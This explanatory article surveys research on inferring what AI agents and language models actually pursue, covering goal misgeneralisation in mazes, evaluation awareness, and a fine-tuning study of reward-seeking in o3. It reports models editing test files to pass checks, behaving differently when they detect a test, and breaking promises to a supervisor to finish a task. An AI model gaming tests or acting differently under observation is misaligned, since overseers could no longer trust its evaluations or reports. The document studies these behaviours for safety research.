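Exact regret is rarely available. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) explains that computing it requires the optimal policy, which is unavailable in complex environments. One alternative is to select levels by *learnability*, favouring those the agent solves only some of the time. This could miss goal misgeneralisation for the same reason as the estimate above, since an agent that always walks past the cheese never solves the level. This is an inference from how the score works. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say only that nobody had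 studied learnability for this problem.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that existing regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels. They propose an estimate that did better. Combined with a new way of generating levels, it consistently outperformed existing methods, especially in larger environments. However, they were looking for levels that demand more complex behaviour. Levels that separate two goals may be quite easy, as cell 7 is, so the improvement may not carry over.

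### What regret needs to know

The adversary needs only the intended reward, the agent's policy and the best return available in each level, not a description of the rival goal. An agent that ignores the cheese will have high regret wherever ignoring it loses a lot of reward, whether the agent is heading for a corner, a dish or something nobody thought of. By contrast, the tests that choose questions by information gain can tell apart only the objectives on the tester's list.

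High regret doesn't reveal an agent's goal, or even show that the goal is wrong, because an incompetent agent with the right goal can also have high regret. This matters little in training, since practice in high-regret levels can correct either problem, but someone using regret to diagnose an agent still has to check its competence. Marklund and colleagues add that measures relative to the best possible outcome can't distinguish harmful results from beneficial but suboptimal ones.

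If the written reward is wrong in the levels where the goals diverge, minimax training can do more harm than random training. Suppose the designers want A's reward but mistakenly write down B's. B then has zero regret everywhere, and A has regrets of 0.105, 0.218 and 0.333 from cells 7, 8 and 9. The adversary would concentrate on those three starts and train A to behave like B. Random training would rarely visit them, so it would reinforce the mistake less.

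*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) suggests, as future work, one way to allow for such errors. The agent would minimise its worst-case regret over a range of assumed correlations between the written reward and the true one.

The available levels must also include some that separate the goals. Agent C, which values y at 0.4, has zero regret from all nine starts in the corridor, so it meets the minimax standard. An adversary that could lengthen the corridor to 21 cells would find that C has a regret of 0.206 from cell 15. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general result for the case where α is zero. Suppose two goals have the same optimal policies on every training input but differ sharply on some other input. If the training process can return any capable agent that is optimal in training, it may return one that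 pursues the wrong goal on that other input.

Training is also harder when the agent can't see everything about its level. Suppose the adversary can hide which end of the eleven-cell corridor holds x, and the agent starts in cell 5. If the adversary picks the end by tossing a coin, no policy can get its expected regret below 0.295. Since C's regret in the long corridor is smaller than that, the adversary has no reason to choose the long corridor, and training doesn't correct C's fault. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* describes this kind of stagnation and proposes a refined objective to overcome it.

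### Why the simpler goal often comes first

The theorems leave open why training should find a corner-seeker in the first place. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, studied this in a version of the corner world without internal walls. They analysed an idealised learner that weighs regret against complexity. After n episodes, it favours the kind of policy with the lowest value of

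nG + λ log n,

where G is the policy's regret and λ measures its complexity. Simple policies have an advantage early on because log n grows quickly at first, but regret dominates in the end. If a corner-seeker is simpler than a cheese-seeker but has higher regret, the learner switches when n / log n equals the difference in complexity divided by the difference in regret.

Suppose the complexities differ by 10 and the corner-seeker's regret is 0.1 higher. The switch then happens after about 650 episodes. The corner-seeker loses return only when the cheese is elsewhere, so making those episodes 100 times rarer cuts its extra regret to 0.001 and delays the switch to about 117,000 episodes, roughly 180 times as many. The switch never happens if the cheese is always in the corner.

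Real training went through similar stages. In one run, the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. At first the agent moved up or left at random, which leads to the corner regardless of where the cheese is. It then learned to pass through the cheese on the way to the corner when it could, and only later went straight for the cheese. Estimated complexity rose sharply as regret fell. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out exactly how their idealised learner relates to ordinary training.

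Which goal an agent learns also depends on which is easiest to notice. In the dish world, the agent saw its surroundings as a stack of grids, with one grid marking the cheese and six identical grids marking the dish. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a single grid for each, even random training was fairly robust when only a small share of levels distinguished the two goals. Adding more grids for the dish made random training much more likely to produce agents that sought the dish, while the adversarial methods stayed about as robust as before.

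### Predicting the goal from the training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict what an agent will pursue outside training. They trained agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze. Some agents then had a second stage of training with a different object. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects and recorded which object it reached first over 100 episodes.

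The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent, although nothing in training required it. For agents trained without distracting objects, a single score per object correctly predicted, in 90% of held-out pairs, which object an agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues saw with the yellow gem, so a tester can't assume that agents in different experiments will prefer the same feature.

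Agents also kept goals from the first stage through the second. Brown and Young model this by giving each colour and shape a value and treating an object's value as the sum of the two. Training on an object raises the values of its features until their sum reaches a target, and more noticeable features gain more.

Suppose, for illustration, that the target is 5, all values start at 0, and shape gains four times as much as colour. Training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 4 and "red" a value of 1. If the next stage uses a red ring, the ring already has a value of 1 because it is red. The remaining 4 points raise "red" to 1.8 and "ring" to 3.2, and "cross" stays at 4. A second agent trained only on red rings values "ring" at 4 and "red" at 1.

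| Training | Value of a red ring | Value of a red cross | Choice between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red rings only | 5 | 1 | Ring, 98% of the time |
| Red crosses, then red rings | 5 | 5.8 | Cross, 69% of the time |

In mazes that contain only red rings, the two agents would pursue the rings equally. They would behave differently in a maze with a ring and a cross, and someone who knew their training histories could have predicted that this maze would distinguish them.

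The model, which has 57 parameters shared across 298 agents, predicted preferences better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the model may not yet capture the effects of order properly. The experiments used one network design, one training algorithm and one run per agent. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which may not hold for some goals.

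## What behaviour alone cannot settle

Every method described so far for inferring an objective assumes something about how the agent chooses, for example that it always picks the best action or that it makes mistakes of a known kind. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that without such an assumption, a tester could know everything an agent would do and still not know its objective.

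### One policy, many planners

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a reward function combined with a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. A planner and a reward are *compatible* with the agent's behaviour if together they produce its policy. Suppose a tester has watched A walk left from all nine cells of the corridor. At least three kinds of pair fit:

| Planner | Value of x | Value of y |
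|---|---|---|
| Fully rational: always takes the best action | 1 | 0 |
| Fully anti-rational: always takes the worst action | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent: does what A does, whatever the reward | anything | anything |

For the anti-rational agent, x is the worst outcome, and it takes the shortest path there because arriving sooner lowers its return. Changing the corridor doesn't help the tester, because reversing the sign of every reward turns the best action into the worst. An anti-rational agent with B's rewards reversed would therefore turn to y at the same detour length as B. The indifferent planner is enough to prove the theorem that any reward function is compatible with any policy.

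Unlike shaping and scaling, which leave an agent's preferences between policies unchanged, this ambiguity extends to whether the agent wants x or wants to avoid it. That makes no difference to someone who only wants to predict A, since every compatible pair gives the same predictions, but it matters to someone who wants to help A. Suppose a helper will carry the agent from cell 5 to one end of the corridor. Going to y loses 0.590 under A's reward, and going to x loses 0.590 under the reversed reward. Tossing a coin loses 0.295 on average under either reward, and no other way of choosing between the two ends has a smaller worst-case average loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever the helper does, some reward function gives it at least half the largest possible regret.

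One might expect simplicity to settle the matter, since an agent that perversely seeks what it least wants seems a contrived explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Their argument has three steps:

1. Take the simplest compatible pair. A short extra program applies the planner to the reward and produces the policy.
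2. Another short program turns the policy into a degenerate pair. One such pair combines zero reward with a planner that ignores rewards. Another gives a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that looks only one step ahead.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair.

Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds very little to the program, so we can't use simplicity to tell a person's real reward function from its opposite.

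The argument has gaps. How much "slightly" amounts to depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. They point out that a full account of human biases would need many numerical details, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A note introducing Armstrong's shorter version of the argument adds that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to the ways machine learning programs penalise complexity.

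Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a tester needs *normative assumptions*, assumptions about the reward or the planner that can't be learned from observation alone. They argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is acting irrationally.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

Any planner that a tester assumes will be at least slightly wrong. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a short-sighted person who walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away to see. A program that assumes the person is far-sighted but makes random mistakes will conclude that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one, or better. In simulations, assuming the wrong planner did much more damage than the irrationality itself.

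The same could happen with C, which values y at 0.4, if it saw only four steps ahead. From cell 6, y is four steps away and x is six, so C would walk to y. A tester who assumed C was far-sighted would conclude that it values y at more than 0.81, twice the true figure. But a tester who knew C was short-sighted could use this to tell it from A. A far-sighted C, like A, walks to x from every cell, while a short-sighted C walks to y from cells 6 to 9. In those cells, a short-sighted A would see nothing it wanted and have no reason to walk to y.

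If the tester is even slightly wrong about the discount or the transition probabilities, the reward function they infer may be far from the true one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. It proves that with any such error, the tester cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true reward functions.

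An error in the discount can do this through shaping. Suppose A's discount is 0.9 but the tester believes it is 0.91. The tester may then accept a version of A's reward shaped with a potential of 100 in cell 1, because at a discount of 0.91 the shaping would not change the optimal behaviour. Stepping into cell 1 adds 91 to the reward, and stepping out subtracts 100. At the real discount of 0.9, losing 100 on the next step is equivalent to losing only 90 at the time of entry, so each visit gains 1. An agent that optimised this reward would step in and out of cell 1 forever and never walk to x.

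Errors about the environment have a similar effect. In the earlier example, an action led to a red or a green room with equal probability. If the tester thinks the chance of red is 51%, a reward of 4,900 for red and −5,100 for green seems to average zero and so looks harmless, but at the true chance of 50% it averages −100.

Skalse and Abate also show that a tiny error in the observed policy can cause a large error in the inferred reward. An agent that values x at 0.001 and one that values it at −0.001 both choose almost at random between x and nothing, so a tester could easily confuse them, although their preferences are opposite. Assuming the wrong temperature, by contrast, is harmless if the tester knows the full policy, because it only rescales the inferred rewards. It caused a problem in the earlier comparison of A and B because the tester had observed choices in only one cell.

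These are worst cases, and the problems with the discount and the environment depend on allowing almost any reward function. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of them, and in the corridor it does. If only x and y carry reward, the cell where B turns round puts the value of y between 0.656 and 0.81 at a discount of 0.9, and between 0.686 and 0.828 at 0.91. Both ranges include B's true value, 0.8. But the tester must be sure that the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward.

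Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They also constructed a case where a tiny error in the model leads to a large error in the reward, but only by distorting the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data. Under a smoothness condition, they proved that

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the assumed choice probabilities.

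The error in the probabilities is measured by KL divergence. The constant c, which must be above zero, is the smallest amount by which the logarithm of any choice probability curves downwards as the reward's parameters change. Roughly, this means that if raising a reward makes an action less likely to be chosen, raising it further never makes the action more likely.

For example, the exponential rule with β = 5 predicts that B will pick y from cell 5 about 36% of the time. If B actually picked it 38% of the time, the tester would estimate its value at 0.83 instead of 0.80. Similarly, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the inferred reward. They tested this in grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, using simulated biases and data from real people.

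Skalse and Abate object that this result assumes a single best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack. They add that two rewards can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite orders. The two sets of theorems are consistent, because Hong and colleagues rule out by assumption the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate's theorems depend on. Hong and colleagues' result is more relevant when the tester has independent reason to think the reward consists of a few known features, as in the corridor.

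### What modest assumptions recover

A tester can also do without a detailed model of the agent's mistakes. Kim and colleagues assume only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. Suppose the tester knows that B never loses more than 0.05 by its choice of which end to walk to. B walks to x from cell 6 and to y from cell 7, so it must value y at between 0.588 and 0.886. This range is wider than for a perfect agent, but it still excludes A and C. The 0.05 limit also rules out the anti-rational explanation, because if B's rewards were reversed, walking to y from cell 7 would lose 0.583 compared with never reaching either end. Zero reward is still consistent with B's behaviour, as it is with any behaviour.

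Kim and colleagues prove that a varied enough group of demonstrators can reveal which rewards make the best policy optimal, even if none of the demonstrators is close to optimal. Their result relies on a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal. For every seriously wrong reward, at least one demonstrator would have to exceed their limit if that reward were the true one. The limits must also be accurate, because a limit that is too low may rule out the true reward, and one that is too high rules out very little.

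*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that is still finding out what it likes, such as someone trying different kinds of film. An observer sees the agent's actions but not its rewards. If the agent's average regret per step falls towards zero, the observer can assume that the agent's latest action is the best one. In the simplest case, where the agent faces the same choice every time, this observer's total loss exceeds the upper bound on the agent's own regret by at most 1.

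This assumption isn't enough to work out how much the agent values each option. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any method of estimating those values, there is some agent for which the average error never falls to zero. The observer can recover the values if the agent gradually settles into the exponential rule, but must also know the inverse temperature and the sum of the rewards.

If we assume only that an agent eventually learns to do well by its own standards, we can therefore tell A from B if they keep starting in cell 7, but we can't tell A from C in the original corridor.

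### Agents that react to being tested

An agent shows *evaluation awareness* if its behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested. Suppose B walks to x whenever there is a camera in the corridor and otherwise follows its usual policy. If the tester films every run, even starting the agents in cells 7 to 9 won't separate B from A.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a formal account of this problem. The agent's choices may depend on any signal that carries information about whether it is being tested, such as the format of a prompt, even if the agent doesn't recognise the test as a test. Its reaction to the signal may be an accident of training or may serve an objective, and the test results can't show which.

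The *indistinguishability set* contains every hypothesis about the agent that predicts exactly the same test results as the true one. Santos-Grueiro's theorem states that no behavioural test can identify the true hypothesis under three assumptions:

- The test covers only a finite set of possible interactions.
- The hypotheses include policies that can react to signs of a test.
- The true hypothesis has a rival that behaves identically in every tested interaction but differently in some others.

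If two policies are equally likely to take any given action at every point in the test, they are also equally likely to produce any given set of results, so no analysis of those results can tell them apart.

Most of the theorem's conclusion follows directly from its assumption that such a rival exists. If the tester allows every possible policy, there is always a rival, whether or not the agent reacts to being tested. For example, the original B is a rival to A when all starts are in cells 1 to 6. If the tester has good reason to consider only a few kinds of policy, the theorem may not apply. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges this and says that, for example, considering only policies without memory could make identification possible. Evaluation awareness makes the assumption more worrying because it can defeat even a test that covers every starting cell.

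In a simulation by Santos-Grueiro, two agents had to cross lava by a bridge that always had guardrails during testing. One agent was always careful, while the other took risky shortcuts when there were few guardrails. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. In later use, when the guardrails were present only half the time, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48.4%.

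Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to give one answer when told in its instructions that it was being tested, and another when told that it was in ordinary use. The model did this on every new prompt if that notice was worded as in training. When the notice was reworded, the model gave the intended answer in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. It gave no valid answer in two-thirds of them, and all but one of its 960 valid answers were the one meant for tests.

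The experiment shows that about 1,500 examples are enough to teach a model to switch policies. Santos-Grueiro takes this as evidence that a general preference for simple policies doesn't prevent such switching. But the training directly rewarded the switch, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one. The rewording results suggest that a crude switch may be easy to disrupt.

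The theorem limits what a tester can conclude when an agent passes a test, but a failure is still informative. If the agent walks to y on camera, the tester can rule out the hypothesis that it always walks to x. The remaining hypotheses need not be equally plausible. A tester who knows how the agent was trained, for example, may have good reason to think that a hidden switch is unlikely.

Making tests resemble ordinary use also helps. Santos-Grueiro proves that an agent's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use can differ by at most √(2I), where I measures how much the available signals reveal about whether the agent is being tested. Suppose the only clue is a light that is on in 55% of tests and 45% of ordinary runs. Then the probability of any action can differ by at most about 10 percentage points. Even a perfect imitation of ordinary use can miss rare situations. The next section describes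 another approach, which changes what a model believes about its situation without giving it signs of a test.

Evidence from inside the agent could shrink the indistinguishability set further. Two models may give the same answers but compute them differently, for instance if only one checks for signs of a test. Santos-Grueiro proposes looking for such differences but did not test the idea or claim that current tools are good enough. The tester would also have to show that an internal difference affects behaviour, which was not true of most features that crosscoders assigned to a single model.

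Computing power sets a separate limit: cryptographic results allow two models to differ on inputs that no efficient search will find.

### Whether an objective is more than behaviour

Watching an agent in every possible environment, without giving it any sign of a test, might still not reveal everything about its objective. Amin and Singh think it would, at least for agents that choose perfectly. They regard behaviourally equivalent reward functions, which can't be told apart in any environment, as the same incentives in different units, like prices in dollars and cents.

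On this view, a difference that seems hidden may show up in an environment that the tester hasn't built. Suppose B walks to x when it is filmed. It may want x when filmed and y otherwise, or it may always want y and walk to x only so that someone will later let it run unfilmed. In a filmed run that it knew to be its last, the first kind of agent would still walk to x, while the second would go to y.

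The view also allows for agents with no single objective. Even if no reward function except zero fits an agent's choices in every environment, the agent may still pursue one goal consistently in some environments and a different goal in others.

One argument against the behavioural view is that two agents with identical source code can optimise different *utility functions*, which assign a number to each possible state of the world. Suppose A and B are copies of a program that collects coins for itself, and they share a room. A acts to bring about a world in which A has all the coins, while B acts to bring about one in which B has them all, so they rank these two worlds in opposite orders even though their code is the same.

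The example shows that source code alone doesn't determine how an agent ranks states of the world, because "for itself" means something different for each copy. It doesn't show that objectives go beyond behaviour, since an observer can see each copy carrying coins to its own pile. If we describe the states from the agent's point of view, as "I have the coins", both copies have the same reward function, and each would do what the other does if they swapped places. An observer can test whether a copy wants coins for itself or for any copy of the program by putting two copies in the same room, since watching one copy alone can't show this.

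An example from Armstrong is harder for the behavioural view to handle. A machine keeps pressing button 0 until someone outside presses button X. It then switches to button 1, and it switches again each time someone presses X. That is its complete program, so no further experiment could reveal anything new about it. Yet there are at least three accounts of what it wants:

- It wants to press button 0, and pressing X overrides that preference, like coercive brain surgery.
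- It wants to press button 1, and pressing X frees it from a constraint, like releasing someone from a tiresome social obligation.
- It always wants to press the button it is pressing, and X changes which one it enjoys.

All three predict the same behaviour in every environment, but they differ on whether pressing X helps the machine, harms it or changes what it wants. A defender of the behavioural view can reply that such a simple machine has no preferences beyond its behaviour, so there is nothing to disagree about. That reply is harder to accept when the agent is a person. If brain surgery changed someone's choices, most of us would want to know whether it had changed what they wanted or only stopped them from acting on it.

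## Language models: changed beliefs and planted objectives

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, an automated *grader* scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader might be a set of tests that a program has to pass, or a second model that judges answers. A model trained this way may do its tasks well because it has learned to serve its users, or because it has learned to seek whatever its grader rewards. The two kinds of model act identically whenever the grader rewards what users want.

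Suppose a scorer in the corridor rewards agents for reaching x. A's objective is to reach x, while a new agent, D, aims to reach whichever end the scorer rewards. Both walk to x from all nine cells, and adding a detour or lengthening the corridor doesn't distinguish them. But if both come to believe that the scorer now rewards y, A still walks to x while D walks to y.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for language models based on this idea. It defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A belief here is information that the model acts on as if it were true. A model can score highly without being a reward-seeker, since it might earn its scores by habit, without representing a grader.

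### Changing a belief outside the prompt

The simplest way to give a model a belief about its grader is to describe the grader in the prompt. In one hand-picked example, a user asked for an odd number, but stray metadata showed a grader that rewarded even ones. A version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from late in training answered 4 to satisfy the grader. But capable models often recognise such a conflict as a test. In another example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote code in the style the user preferred. We can't tell from this whether it was trying to satisfy the user or a hidden grader that it expected to reward following the user's preference.

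A model's written reasoning isn't a reliable guide to its objective either. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, an early and a late version of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of runs, but reasoned about the grader in only 30–32%.

Højmark and colleagues therefore instil the belief through *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which further trains the model on thousands of machine-written articles, memos and textbook chapters that treat a false claim as true. The later test doesn't mention the claim, so the model has less reason to suspect a trick.

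The claims concern choices of Python style that have no right answer, such as whether to build a list with a one-line expression called a comprehension or with an explicit loop. The documents describe only what somebody rewards or prefers. They never show an AI model acting on this information, because the model that reads them might simply imitate the behavior.

### Why the test needs two opposed beliefs

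Suppose a model learns that graders reward comprehensions and starts writing more of them. It may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. Højmark and colleagues call this inference *belief transfer*. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), their shorter account, adds that the training may just have made comprehensions more salient.

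Belief transfer spoiled their early experiments. They trained each model to please one known authority and used documents to teach it a single belief. They saw roughly the same shift whichever authority the documents described. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that European law favoured comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership must endorse the law, and wrote comprehensions.

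The remedy is to make the grader's and users' preferences conflict. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy learns the reverse. If the first copy writes more comprehensions than the second, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'.

A simple calculation shows what this achieves. Suppose each authority's preference pushes the model towards or away from comprehensions with some strength, and a model that knows only the grader's preference assumes that users share it, at 80% strength. The shift between the two copies is then:

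| Model | Pull of grader | Pull of users | Shift, belief about grader only | Shift, opposed beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks reward | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Serves users | 0 | 2 | 3.2 | −4 |
| Weighs both equally | 2 | 2 | 7.2 | 0 |
| Ignores both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Testing with a single belief barely separates the model that serves users from the reward-seeker. Testing with opposed beliefs separates them clearly, but a model strongly influenced by each authority scores zero, as does one influenced by neither, because the test measures only the grader's influence relative to that of the opposing authority.

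### Computing the shift

Højmark and colleagues count how often each copy uses the style in question, and convert the rate R into log-odds, log(R / (1 − R)). The *contrastive gap* is

log-odds in the copy where the grader prefers the style − log-odds in the copy where the grader prefers its opposite.

Measuring changes in percentage points would hide some strong responses. If a model already uses double quotes in 98% of its programs, the rate can rise by only two points. On the log-odds scale, a rise from 98% to 99.5% counts about as much as one from 50% to 80%, because both roughly quadruple the odds.

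To keep the logarithm finite, they add one imaginary program with the style and one without it to each sample. Estimates near 0% or 100% are still sensitive to a few programs. For example, in samples of 300, an increase from no uses to three quadruples the estimated odds.

The full design has four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European regulation, which Højmark and colleagues included as a control and expected to matter little. Each combination of an authority and a preference has about 4,600 documents, and they matched the amount and tone of the text across authorities. Every model version tested has 36 fine-tuned copies, one for each combination of authority pair (six), style choice (three) and direction (two).

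### Checking the method on known cases

To test whether the gap identifies the right authority, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. Researchers use the term *model organism* for a model given a known trait so that it can be studied.

On short Python exercises, the method identified the right authority for all three models. For example, when it set the grader against users, the grader-pleasing model's use of comprehensions shifted by 81 percentage points. The method's one failure on three other sets of coding tasks was that the user-pleasing model appeared to lean slightly towards the grader.

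Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that model's training. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and the user-pleasing version had moved only part of the way towards the user. This is plausible, but it means the sign of a single gap can mislead. The change in the gap between two versions of a model is more reliable. If the documents about one authority happen to be more convincing than those about another, they will bias the gap for both versions, but that bias can't explain why the gap grew.

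### How o3 changed during training

The main experiment compared four versions of o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run for capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew during the run against each of the three other authorities. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little.

That pattern rules out some other explanations. If users had simply lost influence over the model, their influence would also have fallen relative to that of the leadership and European law. If later versions had become more responsive to any authority in the documents, the gaps between the other authorities should have widened too. The growth was clear on the short exercises and on a task about keeping a promise, but mixed on two of the other tasks.

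Højmark and colleagues then repeated the experiment with honesty in place of coding style. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, the model first had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but then couldn't finish its coding task without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

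| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief changed the odds by a factor of 2 for the early version and 68 for the late one. Each figure comes from about 300 runs, so chance variation between runs can't explain the contrast. The published error bars don't show how much the results might vary if someone repeated the fine-tuning.

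The late version had broken its promise at about the same high rate before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion didn't make it dishonest. It became honest when it learned that the grader rewards honesty, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished. Both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate of promise-breaking well below its starting point, probably because they contained so much about honesty.

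A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, gave the same pattern. But the documents described situations much like the promise test, in which some constraint blocks a task, so the experiment shows how the model acts on a belief that plainly applies. It is weaker evidence of how often such beliefs guide the model in ordinary work. In the earlier counts, the early and late versions took actions aimed at the grader about equally often when the clues were in the prompt, so the change during training may be narrower than the promise test suggests.

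### Models that learned to cheat

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two more test cases. It had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on programming tasks, rewarding any solution that passed the tests. Both models learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems, which is a form of *reward hacking*.

A model can cheat in this way out of narrow habit. If it has instead learned more generally to satisfy graders, it should also respond to a grader's preference for comprehensions, which is unrelated to editing tests. Højmark and colleagues measured this response on the short Python exercises. Averaged over the three opponents, the shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. Redwood's researchers already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more deeply.

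This is better evidence than the three model organisms provide. These models' tendency to please the grader came from reinforcement learning with a flawed grader, as it might in ordinary development, and not from training examples that spelled it out. Højmark and colleagues had no part in that training.

### Doubts about the measurement

The strongest reason for doubt is that the increase in reward-seeking failed to replicate when vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks.

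Training may not have made Olmo a reward-seeker, or the method may not have worked on it. Højmark and colleagues needed many rounds of adjustment to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could reflect a poor recipe. Their own models sometimes failed to recall the implanted claims during a task, even though they recalled them when questioned directly. The evidence that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking therefore rests on one run of one model family, along with the two models trained to cheat.

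Fine-tuning also creates a new model, but the conclusions are about the original one. Højmark and colleagues assume that the documents changed only the intended beliefs, but they didn't compare the models before and after on a wide range of unrelated prompts. The model diffing methods described earlier could help check this assumption.

In reply to readers, the researchers also said that fake documents might stop working on models that are better at self-reflection or have a more coherent picture of the world. They thought a developer could probably train even current models to notice implanted facts. They expected that the approach could measure other traits, such as flattery or secret loyalties, but they had barely explored this.

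Finally, the list of authorities is incomplete, because a model that sides with the grader against users may follow something else more strongly than either, such as OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motivations that training would favour about equally.

Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both models that seek the grader's approval for its own sake and models that seek it only as a means, for instance to avoid modification. The two would behave differently once the grader could no longer affect the model's other goals. Researchers could try to tell them apart by making the model believe that a run's score will be thrown away.

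### Why varied training may not separate the goals

In the maze experiments, adding levels where the cheese was away from the corner taught agents to seek the cheese. But a toy mathematical model suggests that more varied training could encourage a language model to seek reward rather than stop it from doing so.

*Physics of RL* uses this model to study when reinforcement learning favours reasoning about reward over behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning. It hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, enough variety could make reward-seeking dominate, however unlikely it was at the start.

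A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a habit's weight relative to unrewarded behaviour doubles in every round in which it earns reward, and that a general habit keeps its gains across different kinds of task. In twenty rounds on one kind of task, a trick specific to that task and a general habit of working out what the grader will reward both grow about a million-fold. If the twenty rounds are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, each trick earns reward in only two rounds and grows fourfold. The general habit still grows about a million-fold, so it can overtake the tricks even if it was 100,000 times rarer at the start. Both the toy model and this calculation depend on gains in one environment carrying over to others.

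But doing the task as intended is also a general strategy. Variety favours it over narrow tricks for the same reason, and doesn't by itself favour either general strategy over the other. Testing such arguments requires measurements. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks changes in traits with the Price equation, which George Price introduced to describe changes in gene frequency under natural selection. If traits pass unchanged from one round to the next, the equation is

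change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with reward / average reward.

Suppose 10% of a model's runs are reward-seeking and earn 0.8 on average, while the rest earn 0.6. The covariance between reward-seeking and reward is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018, and the average reward is 0.62, so the reward-seeking share rises by 0.018 / 0.62 = 0.029, to 12.9%. If both kinds of run earn the same, the covariance is zero and the share doesn't change. Adding new environments doesn't change it either if both kinds earn equal reward in each of them.

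Environments that reward the goals differently may favour the wrong one. Suppose that in 1% of rounds a flawed grader gives full marks for a shortcut and half marks for honest work, and that both goals earn full marks in the other rounds. Reward-seeking then earns an average of 1 per round, and honest work earns 0.995. If reward-seeking started in one run in a thousand, it would appear in half of all runs after about 1,400 rounds.

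In the mazes, the reward was for reaching the cheese, which was the intended goal, so a corner-seeker lost reward whenever the cheese was somewhere else. But a model that seeks high scores from its grader, and correctly predicts what the grader will score highly, never loses reward by doing so. Its regret, measured by the grader's own scores, is zero in every environment, so searching for high-regret levels wouldn't expose it either.

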